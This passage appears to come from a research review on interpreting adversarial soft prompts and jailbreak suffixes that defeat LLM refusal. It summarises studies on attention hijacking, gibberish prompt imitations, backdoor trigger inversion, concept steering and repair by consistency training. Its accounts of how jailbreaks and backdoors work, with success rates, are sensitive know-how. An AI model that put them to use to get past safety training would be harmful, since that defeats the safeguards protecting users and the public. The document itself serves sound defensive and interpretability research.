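None of these studies ran an oracle or an autoencoder on an adversarial soft prompt. Both tools may work less well on such prompts because the tools learned from activations produced by real text. About 95% of the text used for the autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues resembled the text that models learn from before safety training. Adversarial soft prompts match no tokens, and the proof by Mishra and colleagues about steered models suggests that the activations these prompts cause may match no text either.

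An investigator could use the activation shift to measure how unfamiliar these activations are. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the squared distance between two activations at the same position, divided by the typical spread of the original model's activations. A shift of 1 means the activation has moved about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically differ from one another. The paper uses the measure to compare fine-tuned models with their originals, but the same calculation would work for one model with and without a soft prompt.

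A large shift doesn't always make an autoencoder fail. Among models fine-tuned to hide a word, the median shift on prompts about the secret was 0.72 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the FVE fell by 0.31. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the shift was 0.52, but the FVE fell by only 0.05. The original autoencoder became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 that its developers had retrained heavily on code. Checking the FVE on the attacked activations would therefore be a sensible first step. A very low value would be a reason to distrust the text, though a high value would not show that the text was true.

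The investigator could also ask the verbaliser to describe the change instead of the whole activation. For a soft prompt e and a harmful request x, the change at token t of the request is

Δ(t) = h(t; e, x) − h(t; n, x),

where n is a neutral text with as many tokens as the soft prompt has vectors, so that the request occupies the same positions both times. Much of what the request contributes should cancel, which would leave the verbaliser less to echo.

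Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that verbalisers can handle some arithmetic of this kind without further training. They took the activation for a word such as "France", subtracted the one for "Paris" and added the one for "Rome". At the position of the word itself, the verbaliser named the expected answer, here "Italy", in 80% to 87% of its texts, and almost never named the subtracted word. A plain difference such as Δ is probably harder to describe, because it lacks the component that all of a model's activations share. Adding two activations and subtracting one keeps that component.

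They also described plain differences between fine-tuned models and their originals, using prompts unrelated to the secret word. The verbaliser could recover the secret for most models, but "book" appeared in the texts for nearly every model, so finding it was weak evidence that it was the secret. Further training on differences, with a reward for naming the right word, raised the average rate at which Qwen2.5-7B's verbaliser named new secrets from 9.2% to 35.8%. For a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10%.

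The verbaliser was less successful when the fine-tuning had changed a broader behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice. An auditing program used the verbaliser's texts to work out what had changed, and a judge graded its answers from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.67, compared with 3.18 using an activation oracle, 3.55 using an older method with no trained verbaliser, and 1.80 for a program that could only question the models. The texts usually opened with a remark about genre or format, which the auditing program tended to mistake for the main finding. The effect of an adversarial soft prompt may be more like a broad change in behaviour than a hidden noun.

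Even a correct description of Δ might just be "the model is about to comply", which is true of any successful attack. An investigator could try to remove this shared effect by comparing two successful attacks, such as the soft prompt and a readable jailbreak, so that compliance largely cancels and leaves their differences. Comparisons with harmless soft prompts and random vectors of the same size would show which themes in the descriptions come from strange inputs in general.

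If one theme recurred across many requests, it would be a reasonable guess at how the attack works. The reconstructor could turn that theme back into a direction in the model's activations, and the investigator could remove that direction during the attack to see whether the model starts refusing again.

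## Why text with the same effect may not explain it

A decoded text that closely matches the effect of a soft prompt may not explain how the soft prompt works. A model can respond in much the same way to a sentence and to a string of gibberish, and a fluent text can have a strong effect that has nothing to do with its subject.

### Measuring functional match

Suppose a decoder turns the engineer's rhyming soft prompt into "Reply in rhyme". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model has only three possible answers to a question, with these probabilities:

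| Answer | With the soft prompt | With "Reply in rhyme" |
|---|---|---|
| A couplet | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A limerick | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Plain prose | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The answer rhymes 90% of the time with either prompt, so counting rhymes shows no difference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does show one. If P(d) is the probability of output d with the soft prompt and Q(d) is its probability with the text, then

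KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d) · ln[P(d) / Q(d)]

= 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.1)

≈ 0.55 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.39.

A perfect match would score 0. Swapping P and Q changes the score to 0.53. Putting the soft prompt first gives the most weight to the answers it usually produces.

A real model can give too many answers to list, so *Prompts have evil twins* estimates the divergence by sampling answers with the first prompt and averaging ln P(d) − ln Q(d) over them. The divergence can be large for long answers because small differences at each token add up.

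### Gibberish that imitates ordinary prompts

The same work used this measure to search for new prompts that imitate known ones. A program recorded 100 answers to an ordinary request, then changed the tokens of a trial prompt step by step to make those answers more likely. The basic search did not reward readability.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search produced a string of word fragments that included "of stars efect" and had a divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4, a language model given the same 100 answers, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. A typical answer to the original prompt was about 80 times less probable after the gibberish than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

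Across 100 requests, searches that started from GPT-4's suggestions improved on them 92% of the time. Adding a reward for fluency made the results more readable but usually worsened the functional match. An investigator who picked the best-matching decoded text could therefore end up with one of the least readable.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied how models process these imitations. They used 17 open models with up to about 3 billion parameters, plus a small one they had trained on children's stories. For the small model, one original prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its imitation starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table" and ends with "waved glanced dancers."

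To measure a token's influence, they removed it and calculated the divergence between the full prompt and the shortened one. These were the most influential tokens in the pair:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | full stop (14.80) | "Tom" (7.65) | "played" (2.13) |
| Imitation | full stop (16.23) | "Bee" (2.75) | "dancers" (0.74) |

The imitation has a similar effect to the original and also contains the word "Tom". But removing that word had an effect of at most 0.74 in the imitation, compared with 7.65 in the original.

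In most prompts, one token had much more influence than the rest, and it was often a punctuation mark. Melamed and colleagues attribute this to the last token's strong influence on what the model writes next. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern as gibberish ones. The most important token in a decoded attack could therefore be one that a reader hardly notices.

Melamed and colleagues could check the training data for only two models, and for both, the imitations also relied more on tokens that were rare in that data. They suggest that models may have learned less about these tokens, which could make the tokens especially useful to the search. If so, a rare word's dictionary meaning may be a poor guide to its effect on the model.

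Simple classifiers could tell the imitations from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, using only a few numbers from the activation at the last token. Classifiers trained to tell ordinary prompts from random ones did little better than chance, so the first classifiers were probably not just detecting nonsense. In models trained to follow instructions, a prompt and its imitation led to similar predictions in the early layers, different ones in the middle layers, and similar ones again only in the last few layers.

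These results call for some caution. Melamed and colleagues kept pairs with a divergence of up to 10, so some imitations were far from exact. When they set the most distinctive numbers in the activations to zero, both kinds of prompt were impaired about equally in most layers. The differences the classifiers found may therefore have little to do with how the imitations work.

Distinct activations alone also mean little. Nikolaou and colleagues found them even in pairs of prompts that produced the same answer and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow instead of a colon. The classifiers' success is more informative because it shows a consistent difference across many pairs.

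Prompts that produce the same behaviour, then, don't necessarily have the same meaning or get processed in the same way, though they can. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a model can use the same internal components for differently worded prompts for the same task. Copying those components' activations from one wording to another improved the model's performance, whereas copying activations from a related task didn't have the same effect.

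Gibberish can also preserve meaning. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models answered questions about garbled versions of texts with 82.0% of their accuracy on the originals in one dataset and 61.6% in another. But the search for those versions favoured strings that models could translate back into the original text. Any meaning that imitations preserve is a by-product, because the search for them rewarded only the similarity of the outputs they produced.

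*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* used soft prompts to imitate a model's answers under instructions such as talking like a pirate. By most measures, the answers resembled the original ones at least as closely as a second run of the original instruction did. Yet attempts to decode the soft prompts recovered isolated words at best. When the paper searched for text prompts instead of soft prompts, one result included the words "Speak pirate tone".

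### Fluent text with an unrelated subject

The opposite problem is text that is easy to read but whose subject seems unrelated to its effect. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) found that fluent text decoded from adversarial vectors could stop a model from refusing, even though the text was about unrelated everyday matters.

A harmless experiment suggests how this might happen. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a six-sentence story about a woman walking along a path, then asked it whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The probability of "yes" was 6% with the original story and 99.93% with a version that reworded each sentence but kept its meaning.

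The log-odds of "yes", ln[p / (1 − p)] where p is its probability, rose by about 10, from −2.8 to 7.3. If the six sentences contributed equally, each would add about 1.7, which alone would raise the probability only from 6% to about 25%.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that such effects are roughly additive in many models, with a simple sum typically explaining about three quarters of the variation in the log-odds. In one 20-sentence story, the influence was spread about as widely as if 18 sentences had contributed equally. Boix-Adsera and Tessler call the effect a major hurdle for interpretability because a reader wouldn't find a single sentence or idea that changed the answer.

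These experiments used questions with two permitted answers, and refusal may be harder to change. They still show that a text can have a large effect that neither its subject nor any single part explains.

### Where the inference breaks

When a decoder turns a soft prompt into text, the content of that text may not explain why the soft prompt works, even if both stop the model from refusing.

This assumes that the text works because of its content. The story about the walk worked because of wording that didn't change its meaning. A decoded text could also work because of its punctuation or length, or by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. An investigator could start by paraphrasing the text. If the paraphrase doesn't work, the content alone wasn't enough.

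The reasoning also assumes that the text and the soft prompt work in the same way, and the imitations give reason to doubt this. The doubt is greater if the test records only whether the model complied, because many unrelated inputs can make a model comply. It is also greater if the text reproduces only part of the soft prompt's effect, as with the translations by Kongsomjit and colleagues that retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

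Even if the text had exactly the same effect as the soft prompt, different explanations of that effect would still be possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. Looking inside the model doesn't necessarily settle which one is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), small networks had many incompatible explanations that all passed strict causal tests.

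A correct explanation can also fail as a prompt. Suppose an adversarial soft prompt works by suppressing the model's representation of harm. An accurate description of this would explain the attack, but typing it into the model would probably not prevent a refusal. Researchers who choose decoded texts by how well they work as prompts could therefore discard the correct explanation and keep a misleading one.

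### Patterns across many texts

The best reply is that researchers can compare many decoded texts. If many of the successful ones were numbered lists, or read like business memos, that shared format or register might explain their success even if their subjects were unrelated.

In one experiment, Boix-Adsera and Tessler put a harmless list of animals before the question about causing harm. The list that pushed a larger Qwen model furthest towards "yes" included a wasp, a rat, a viper, a locust and a vulture. The list that pushed it furthest towards "no" included a snow leopard, a penguin and a red panda. A single animal reveals little, but the lists suggest that the model accepts harm more readily after reading about animals that people dislike. This is only a guess from two lists, but it would be easy to test with new ones.

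Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked for patterns in 208 gibberish prompts for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each ten-token prompt made the model produce exactly the same continuation as an ordinary passage. The last token often led naturally into the continuation. In 73% of the prompts, the researchers could delete at least one token without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens had many unrelated substitutes, but others had only a few, often with a related meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

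People could partly tell which tokens mattered. The four researchers read the prompts together with the outputs and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. But knowing the output makes it easier to find a plausible connection between it and the prompt.

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the tests on the ordinary passages and found much the same patterns. The last token was again the most important, and on average they could delete 61% of the tokens without changing the output. The patterns therefore seem to reflect how models process prompts in general. Without this comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken them for a mechanism specific to gibberish.

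### The control texts this would need

A style shared by many decoded attacks might come from the decoder, or it might be common in texts that have no effect on refusal. Suppose 60% of the successful decoded texts were numbered lists. If 60% of the texts decoded from harmless soft prompts were lists too, the format would reveal nothing about the attacks. Several kinds of control text would help to separate the possibilities:

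| Control texts | Alternative explanation they would test |
|---|---|
| Texts decoded from harmless soft prompts | The decoder tends to write this way |
| Texts decoded from random vectors of the same size | Unfamiliar vectors produce this style |
| Texts decoded from adversarial soft prompts that don't themselves defeat refusal | The style is common in decoded attacks but doesn't help them work |
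| Ordinary texts of the same length, in the same place in the prompt | Any added text would weaken refusal |
| The same content in a different style, and different content in the same style | The content has the effect, not the style |

Length needs particular care because it can create a pattern by itself. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested whether telling a model to love a number affects which animal it prefers, and whether the reverse effect matches. For two small Qwen models, one way of scoring one-, two- and three-digit numbers together gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.23. Adjusting for the number of digits changed these to −0.05 and −0.03, so the apparent link had come from differences between shorter and longer numbers.

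Researchers would also have to limit how many patterns they tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon's brain. The analysis had tested many brain locations without correcting for chance findings. If researchers checked 100 unrelated features of decoded texts, about five would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. They should therefore test any pattern they find in one set of texts on a separate set.

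If numbered lists passed all these tests, researchers would have good evidence that the format helps text get past the model's refusals. They would still have to intervene on the model while it processes the soft prompt's vectors to find out whether the original soft prompt exploits the same weakness.

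## Whether a decoded concept is the cause of a safety failure

Suppose many of the texts decoded from one adversarial soft prompt mention fiction. Perhaps the soft prompt makes the model treat harmful requests as requests for stories, and safety training included too few stories. That cause would be easy to state, as would a role, a format or a neglected topic, and a developer could act on it by adding stories to the training data. But if the soft prompt's vectors only disturb the model's processing, for example by drawing its attention away from the request, the fiction in the texts does not explain why the model complied.

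Researchers have found signs of both kinds of cause, mostly in attacks made of ordinary tokens. Many of their tests would also work on soft prompts because they measure or change activations, which doesn't require a readable input.

### Explanations of why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a harmless-looking instruction makes the model begin its reply agreeably, a refusal becomes an implausible continuation, so the model tends to answer.

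The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text before safety training than during it. It may therefore be able to read a request written in a code even though safety training never taught it to refuse requests in that form.

A decoded text could name a possible cause of a safety failure. Wei and colleagues tested their own explanations of such failures by changing the text of their attacks. When they replaced an agreeable opening with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When they inverted the rules, the model complied with none of the harmful requests in their dataset. The inverted rules had much the same layout as the originals, so their content evidently mattered.

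They also used the explanations to design new attacks, which succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are now old. Successful predictions support an explanation, but an attack can work for a reason its designer didn't have in mind.

Safety training can fail on prompts that differ from its examples much less than a coded message does. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested natural questions related to requests the models refused. The questions weren't designed to trick the models, but they drew out harmful answers with a success rate of 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend too much on a request's surface features and too little on its intent. If so, a decoded text might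 be one of thousands of wordings that work, and a developer who fixed only that one would achieve very little.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks more generally as failures of invariance. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other material, such as a scene from a film, and the model's response changes although the harmful intent is the same. The paper also includes sycophancy in this category, because a model that answers a question correctly may switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests it.

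Their remedy trains a model to respond as if the added material were absent. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the plain request x, which it refuses. The student, which is the copy in training, receives the jailbroken version x̃ and writes a reply. For each token yₜ in the reply, the program computes

δₜ = log Pr(yₜ | x̃, earlier tokens; student) − log Pr(yₜ | x, earlier tokens; teacher).

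Training lowers this difference on average. Suppose the student begins its reply with "Sure", and it gave that word a probability of 0.8 while the teacher gave it 0.01. Then δ is ln(0.8 / 0.01) ≈ 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If both had given it the same probability, δ would be zero. Here the student learns from its own current replies, whereas an earlier form of consistency training uses replies the teacher wrote in advance.

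Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions, then tested them on 100 other requests. Training reduced the jailbreak success rate on the test requests from between 32% and 38% to at most 1% with the new method and at most 4% with the earlier one. A harder test used an attacker model trained separately against each defended model. These attackers succeeded about 97% of the time on undefended models and about 1% of the time or less on models trained with the new method. For the earlier method, the abstract implies that 13% of these attacks succeeded, but the results section gives an average of 5%.

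"Failure of invariance" describes what went wrong without identifying what the added material did to the model. The training doesn't need to identify this either, because it uses only pairs of prompts. This weakens the practical case for decoding, because a developer could in principle put a soft prompt into x̃ and train the model to ignore it without decoding it. However, Han and colleagues tested only attacks written in text, and their method depends on the model already refusing the plain request.

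### A readable concept in a gibberish attack

An unreadable attack may still work through a concept that has a name. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts in attacks that add a string of meaningless tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. An optimiser chooses the tokens for their effect, much as it chooses the numbers in a soft prompt.

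They first built a list of 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, each paired with an opposite, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about the concept and 1,000 about its opposite. The researchers ran the stories through the model under study and computed

v = average activation for the concept − average activation for its opposite.

An activation that points in a similar direction to v is evidence that the model is representing the concept. The vectors also identified their concepts in real conversations and web pages, so they don't just reflect the style of the invented stories.

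Scherbakov and colleagues then compared the activation at the last token before the model's reply with and without the suffix. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards "ciphered-request fulfilment", or carrying out a request written in code. Gemma 2 9B shifted towards a similar concept, "decode-then-comply", though it shifted more towards eight others. These results fit mismatched generalisation surprisingly well. The models may process a meaningless suffix somewhat like a coded message, a type of input that safety training covers poorly.

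But the other concepts on the list make this reading less certain. The ten concepts that shifted most in Gemma had almost equal changes in cosine similarity, between 0.139 and 0.153. They included disclosing secrets during role play, helping to make biological weapons and assisting in human extinction. Each of these is unlikely to be a separate reason the model complied.

The concept vectors also overlap. In Qwen3-8B, four directions accounted for half of the variation among the 1,036 vectors, and the vectors for warmth and empathy had a cosine similarity of 0.94. A general shift towards harmful compliance would therefore look like a shift towards many specific concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues treat a large reading as evidence for a concept but not as proof of a mechanism, because a related concept could produce the same reading.

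A useful comparison would be a meaningless string that doesn't stop the model from refusing. If that string raised the "ciphered-request" reading just as much, the reading would reflect how strange the input looks, not why the model complies.

### Attacks that crowd out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) explain similar attacks without naming any concept. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, they studied attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They analysed 1,200 meaningless suffixes for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, focusing on the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply.

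To find out which connections mattered, the researchers took successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking the path to the formatting tokens made the attack fail almost every time, while blocking other paths did so only occasionally, so the path to the formatting tokens was necessary for nearly all of the attacks. The researchers also copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request. The model then complied in most cases, so those outputs were usually sufficient for the attack to succeed.

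These experiments also bear on whether a universal soft prompt just pushes the model into an agreeable opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the agreeable opening themselves and blocked the same path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed, so the suffixes were evidently doing more than producing the first few words. It is unknown whether the same is true of soft prompts, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with them in place of the suffixes.

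The researchers then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed at the last token before the reply. Let a be the whole attention output at that token in one layer, and a_S the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (a_S · a) / ‖a‖².

Suppose a is (4, 2), with (3, 2) coming from the suffix and (1, 0) from the harmful request. The dominance of the suffix is (3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 20 = 0.8, and that of the request is 4 / 20 = 0.2. The dominance values for all parts of the input always sum to 1.

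The optimised suffixes were about one and a half times as dominant as other added texts, including jailbreaks written by people. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the attention output and the harmful request almost none. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant (correlation 0.55). The relationship held even among attempts that ended in a refusal, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model complying.

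This suggests that a model sometimes fails to refuse because too little information about the harmful request reaches the position where the reply begins. The model can still answer the request, presumably because later tokens in the reply can attend to it directly. Decoding the suffix as "a coded message" or "a story" would not reveal this cause, which depends on how much the suffix contributes rather than what it means.

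*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) found that random noise in the input vectors can also break refusal in open-weight models, although some of the models tested often complied without it. The noise carries no message, so text decoded from it could not reveal one. But the noise could disguise a request the way misspellings do, in which case the failure might still count as mismatched generalisation.

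The concept readings and the attention measurements are compatible. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how strongly the suffix affects the last token before the reply, but did not determine which directions it pushes the activation in. Scherbakov and colleagues decoded concepts from the activation at that same token. A suffix might both weaken the request's influence on that token and make what remains of the request look like a coded message. Testing whether both effects matter would require changing one while holding the other fixed.

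### Removing or adding the named concept

If a concept causes a model to comply, removing it during the attack should restore refusal, and adding it to a plain harmful request should make refusal less likely. As in the nursery-book example, both tests need a control that makes an equally large change in an unrelated direction.

Scherbakov and colleagues carried out the removal test. For each model, they chose the five concepts that the suffixes had shifted most at one layer. They then changed the activation x at the last token before the reply to

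x + 0.5 · ‖x‖ · v,

where v has length 1 and points towards the safe end of one concept. An automated judge scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1:

| Model | Attack alone | Pushed towards the safe end of a concept | Pushed in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The third column shows averages over the five concepts, and the last shows averages over three random directions. For Qwen, a random push removed more than a quarter of the harm, so the comparison was needed. The concepts still had a much larger effect. The attack had hardly worked on Gemma, so there was little harm for any push to remove.

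Under the same pushes, Llama and Gemma refused none of 100 harmless prompts on safety grounds, and Qwen refused at most 0.6%. The concepts therefore seem to affect how the models handle harmful requests in particular.

But the experiment doesn't show that "ciphered-request fulfilment" in particular caused the failure. All five concepts concern safety, and their vectors probably overlap, so pushing along any of them may strengthen refusal in general, which could restore refusal whatever caused the failure. A stricter test would push along the vectors of safety concepts that the attack had barely shifted. If they restored refusal equally well, naming "ciphered-request fulfilment" wouldn't help explain the failure.

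Adding a concept can test whether it is sufficient to cause a failure. When Scherbakov and colleagues pushed Qwen further towards the harmful ends of the concepts, the score rose only from 0.527 to 0.586 at most. But the attack was already in place and may have had most of its possible effect. A more revealing test would add the "ciphered-request" direction to a plain harmful request and check whether the model complied. If it did, the concept would be sufficient by itself, although the original attack might still have worked in another way.

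To run this test on a decoded soft prompt, an investigator without an autoencoder's reconstructor could build the concept vector from paired texts, such as the same text with and without a fictional setting. The test should cover many harmful requests before anyone calls fiction the cause, because steering with the vector can succeed on a few by luck.

### Planting a weakness for the decoder to find

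Another way to test a decoder is to give a model a known weakness and see whether the decoder finds it. The cue words in SNLI and the secret words that models learned to hide were tests of this sort, but neither involved refusal. The closest safety research is on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains a model to show in response to a chosen phrase, called the trigger. Trigger inversion means trying to recover that phrase from the trained model.

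Since the researchers know the planted phrase, they can compare it with the recovered text. But *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that the developers of several earlier methods had not shown that those methods found the planted trigger. A method might instead produce a different phrase that also sets off the backdoor.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the words that most strongly sway a model may not be the ones that caused its failure. The researchers planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a small model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. When they added the trigger, the model labelled every negative review in the test as positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The planted word "seriously" ranked 830th, while "effective" ranked first and "adept" and "proficient" were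 also in the top ten. Favourable words like these would sway even a model with no backdoor.

To find the trigger, Li and colleagues penalised words that changed the model's activations in much the same way as a genuine change in sentiment. They computed the average difference between the activations for genuine negative reviews and those for genuine positive ones, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the change caused by each word matched it. The similarity was 0.33 for "Effective" and 0.10 for "seriously". With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place in the ranking and "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

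A decoder for adversarial soft prompts could make the same mistake. If it ranked texts by effect alone, it would favour words such as "Sure", which would push a model towards compliance just as "Effective" pushed it towards "positive". Penalising texts that act through the model's ordinary mechanism for compliance might reveal a less obvious cause, but it would hide the true cause if the soft prompt used that mechanism too, for instance by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one.

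Li and colleagues optimised vectors, as in a soft prompt, only to detect whether a model had a backdoor. They used a separate search over real tokens to name the trigger.

The approach also works on larger models that write longer answers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested it on four models with up to 12 billion parameters. The approach recovered a three-token trigger in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and the texts, compared with 7 to 19 for a baseline method. For another trigger, "Briefly", it succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, and the baseline in none.

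Backdoors that undo refusal are a closer match to adversarial soft prompts. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined two chat models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Words other than the planted trigger also set off the behaviour, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Training on one phrase had evidently created a broader weakness. Recovered text could therefore set off the behaviour without being the phrase that caused the weakness. Similarly, text decoded from a soft prompt could work without explaining why safety training failed.

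Whether a method finds a planted weakness can also depend on how it was planted. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in a model's parameters without running the model. It named a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of the 16 whose designer had adapted the training to evade it. Nobody deliberately hides an ordinary gap in safety training, so this failure may matter less here. Still, a decoder that finds one artificial weakness may miss a natural one that is spread across the model differently.

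Researchers could test decoders for adversarial soft prompts by training two copies of a model to refuse harmful requests, leaving poems out of one copy's training data. They would then optimise many soft prompts against each copy, decode them, and check whether poetry appeared more often in the texts from the copy trained without poems.

If poetry didn't appear, the decoder might not be at fault. The optimiser searches for anything that produces compliance, and it might have found an easier weakness than the planted one. Before blaming the decoder, the researchers would need to show that the soft prompts exploited the planted gap. They could remove the poetry concept from the activations and check whether refusal returned. The planting test therefore depends on the intervention test, at least for soft prompts.

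### Repairing the weakness

A developer will care most about whether a diagnosis leads to a repair that works on new attacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement from a repair based on a model's internal features. But the experiment shows how a repair can work without establishing what caused the failure.

They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of active features chosen from a much larger set. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, it produces numbers and not descriptions. It converts an activation x into features z and back again:

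z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz.

W, b and D are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ and penalises large feature values, which keeps most features at zero. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B had 65,536 features. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, but training does not guarantee this.

Suresh and colleagues ran the model on 9,938 written jailbreaks, of which 46% succeeded. They picked the 100 features whose activation at the last token of the prompt correlated most strongly with success. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these features, and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference was inevitable because they had chosen the features for their correlation with success. The researchers interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that distract the model from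 refusing.

They then trained the model so that the features for successful jailbreaks moved closer to the average features for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 jailbreaks left out of training, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 0.09 percentage points. Its refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 3.5% to 3.0%, so it hadn't just started refusing everything.

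The result shows that changing the model's state just before the reply can restore refusal on many jailbreaks it hasn't seen, but not that the extra features had caused the model to comply. The training pulled activations towards the state that normally precedes a refusal, which could restore refusal whatever had gone wrong earlier. The repair also didn't require anyone to name a feature, so it doesn't test whether a named concept was the right diagnosis. Training towards the same state with randomly chosen features would help show whether the selected ones mattered.

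Two other results from the same work suggest a more general effect. A classifier that counted extra features separated successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks only 68% of the time, which leaves much of the difference unexplained. When the researchers used their method to help Llama answer questions about faulty speech transcripts, accuracy rose from 49% to 58%, but it also rose from 60% to 68% on clean text. Clean text has no transcription errors to correct, so much of the benefit probably came from something else in the training.

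The new jailbreaks also came from the same collection as the training examples, so they weren't necessarily a new type of attack. The researchers didn't optimise fresh soft prompts against the repaired model. Han and colleagues set a harder test by training a new attacker against each repaired model.

Researchers can also repair a safety failure by targeting a mechanism that no concept describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of attention contributions to the formatting tokens before the reply. On prompts where the suffixes had succeeded 60% of the time, success fell to between 9% and 24% on three models, and scores on two general tests fell by about two percentage points at most. This supports their explanation better than a general increase in refusal would, because the change targeted the mechanism they had identified. But they tested the change on the same kind of attack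 that had suggested the explanation.

Testing a repair based on a decoded soft prompt requires a matching control. If the decoded text suggests that fictional framing causes the failure, the developer could train one copy of the model to refuse harmful requests in stories and another to refuse the same number of harmful requests without stories. Comparing the copies would separate the benefit of the diagnosis from that of extra safety training. It would also account for the possibility that any change to the parameters makes the original soft prompt less effective.

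The developer should then optimise new soft prompts against both copies. If the copy trained on stories resists the old soft prompt but is as easy to break with new ones as the other copy, fiction might explain that attack without being a general weakness. If it also resists the new ones better than the other copy does, the evidence that fiction is a general weakness would be much stronger.

### Measuring a weakness without decoding it

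Every repair may look like a failure if the only test is whether an attacker can find a new soft prompt, because vectors can produce a huge range of outputs and a long enough soft prompt may always succeed. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, suggests it is more informative to measure how many vectors an optimiser needs to produce a behaviour. The fewer it needs, the closer the behaviour is to what the model does by default.

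For a model M, a set of examples D and a maximum acceptable error T, this "conditional distance" is

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which error(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where n is the number of vectors in the soft prompt. Nordby tried the idea on harmless tasks, one of which was to make a model repeat a string of tokens indefinitely. These are the errors for a model with 70 million parameters:

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Repeating one token | Repeating nine tokens |
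|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 |

With T set at 0.01, and counting only the sizes in the table, a soft prompt needs four vectors to make the model repeat one token and 64 to make it repeat nine tokens. Soft prompts of any size barely improved the models' prediction of ordinary text, as expected, since the models already do that by default.

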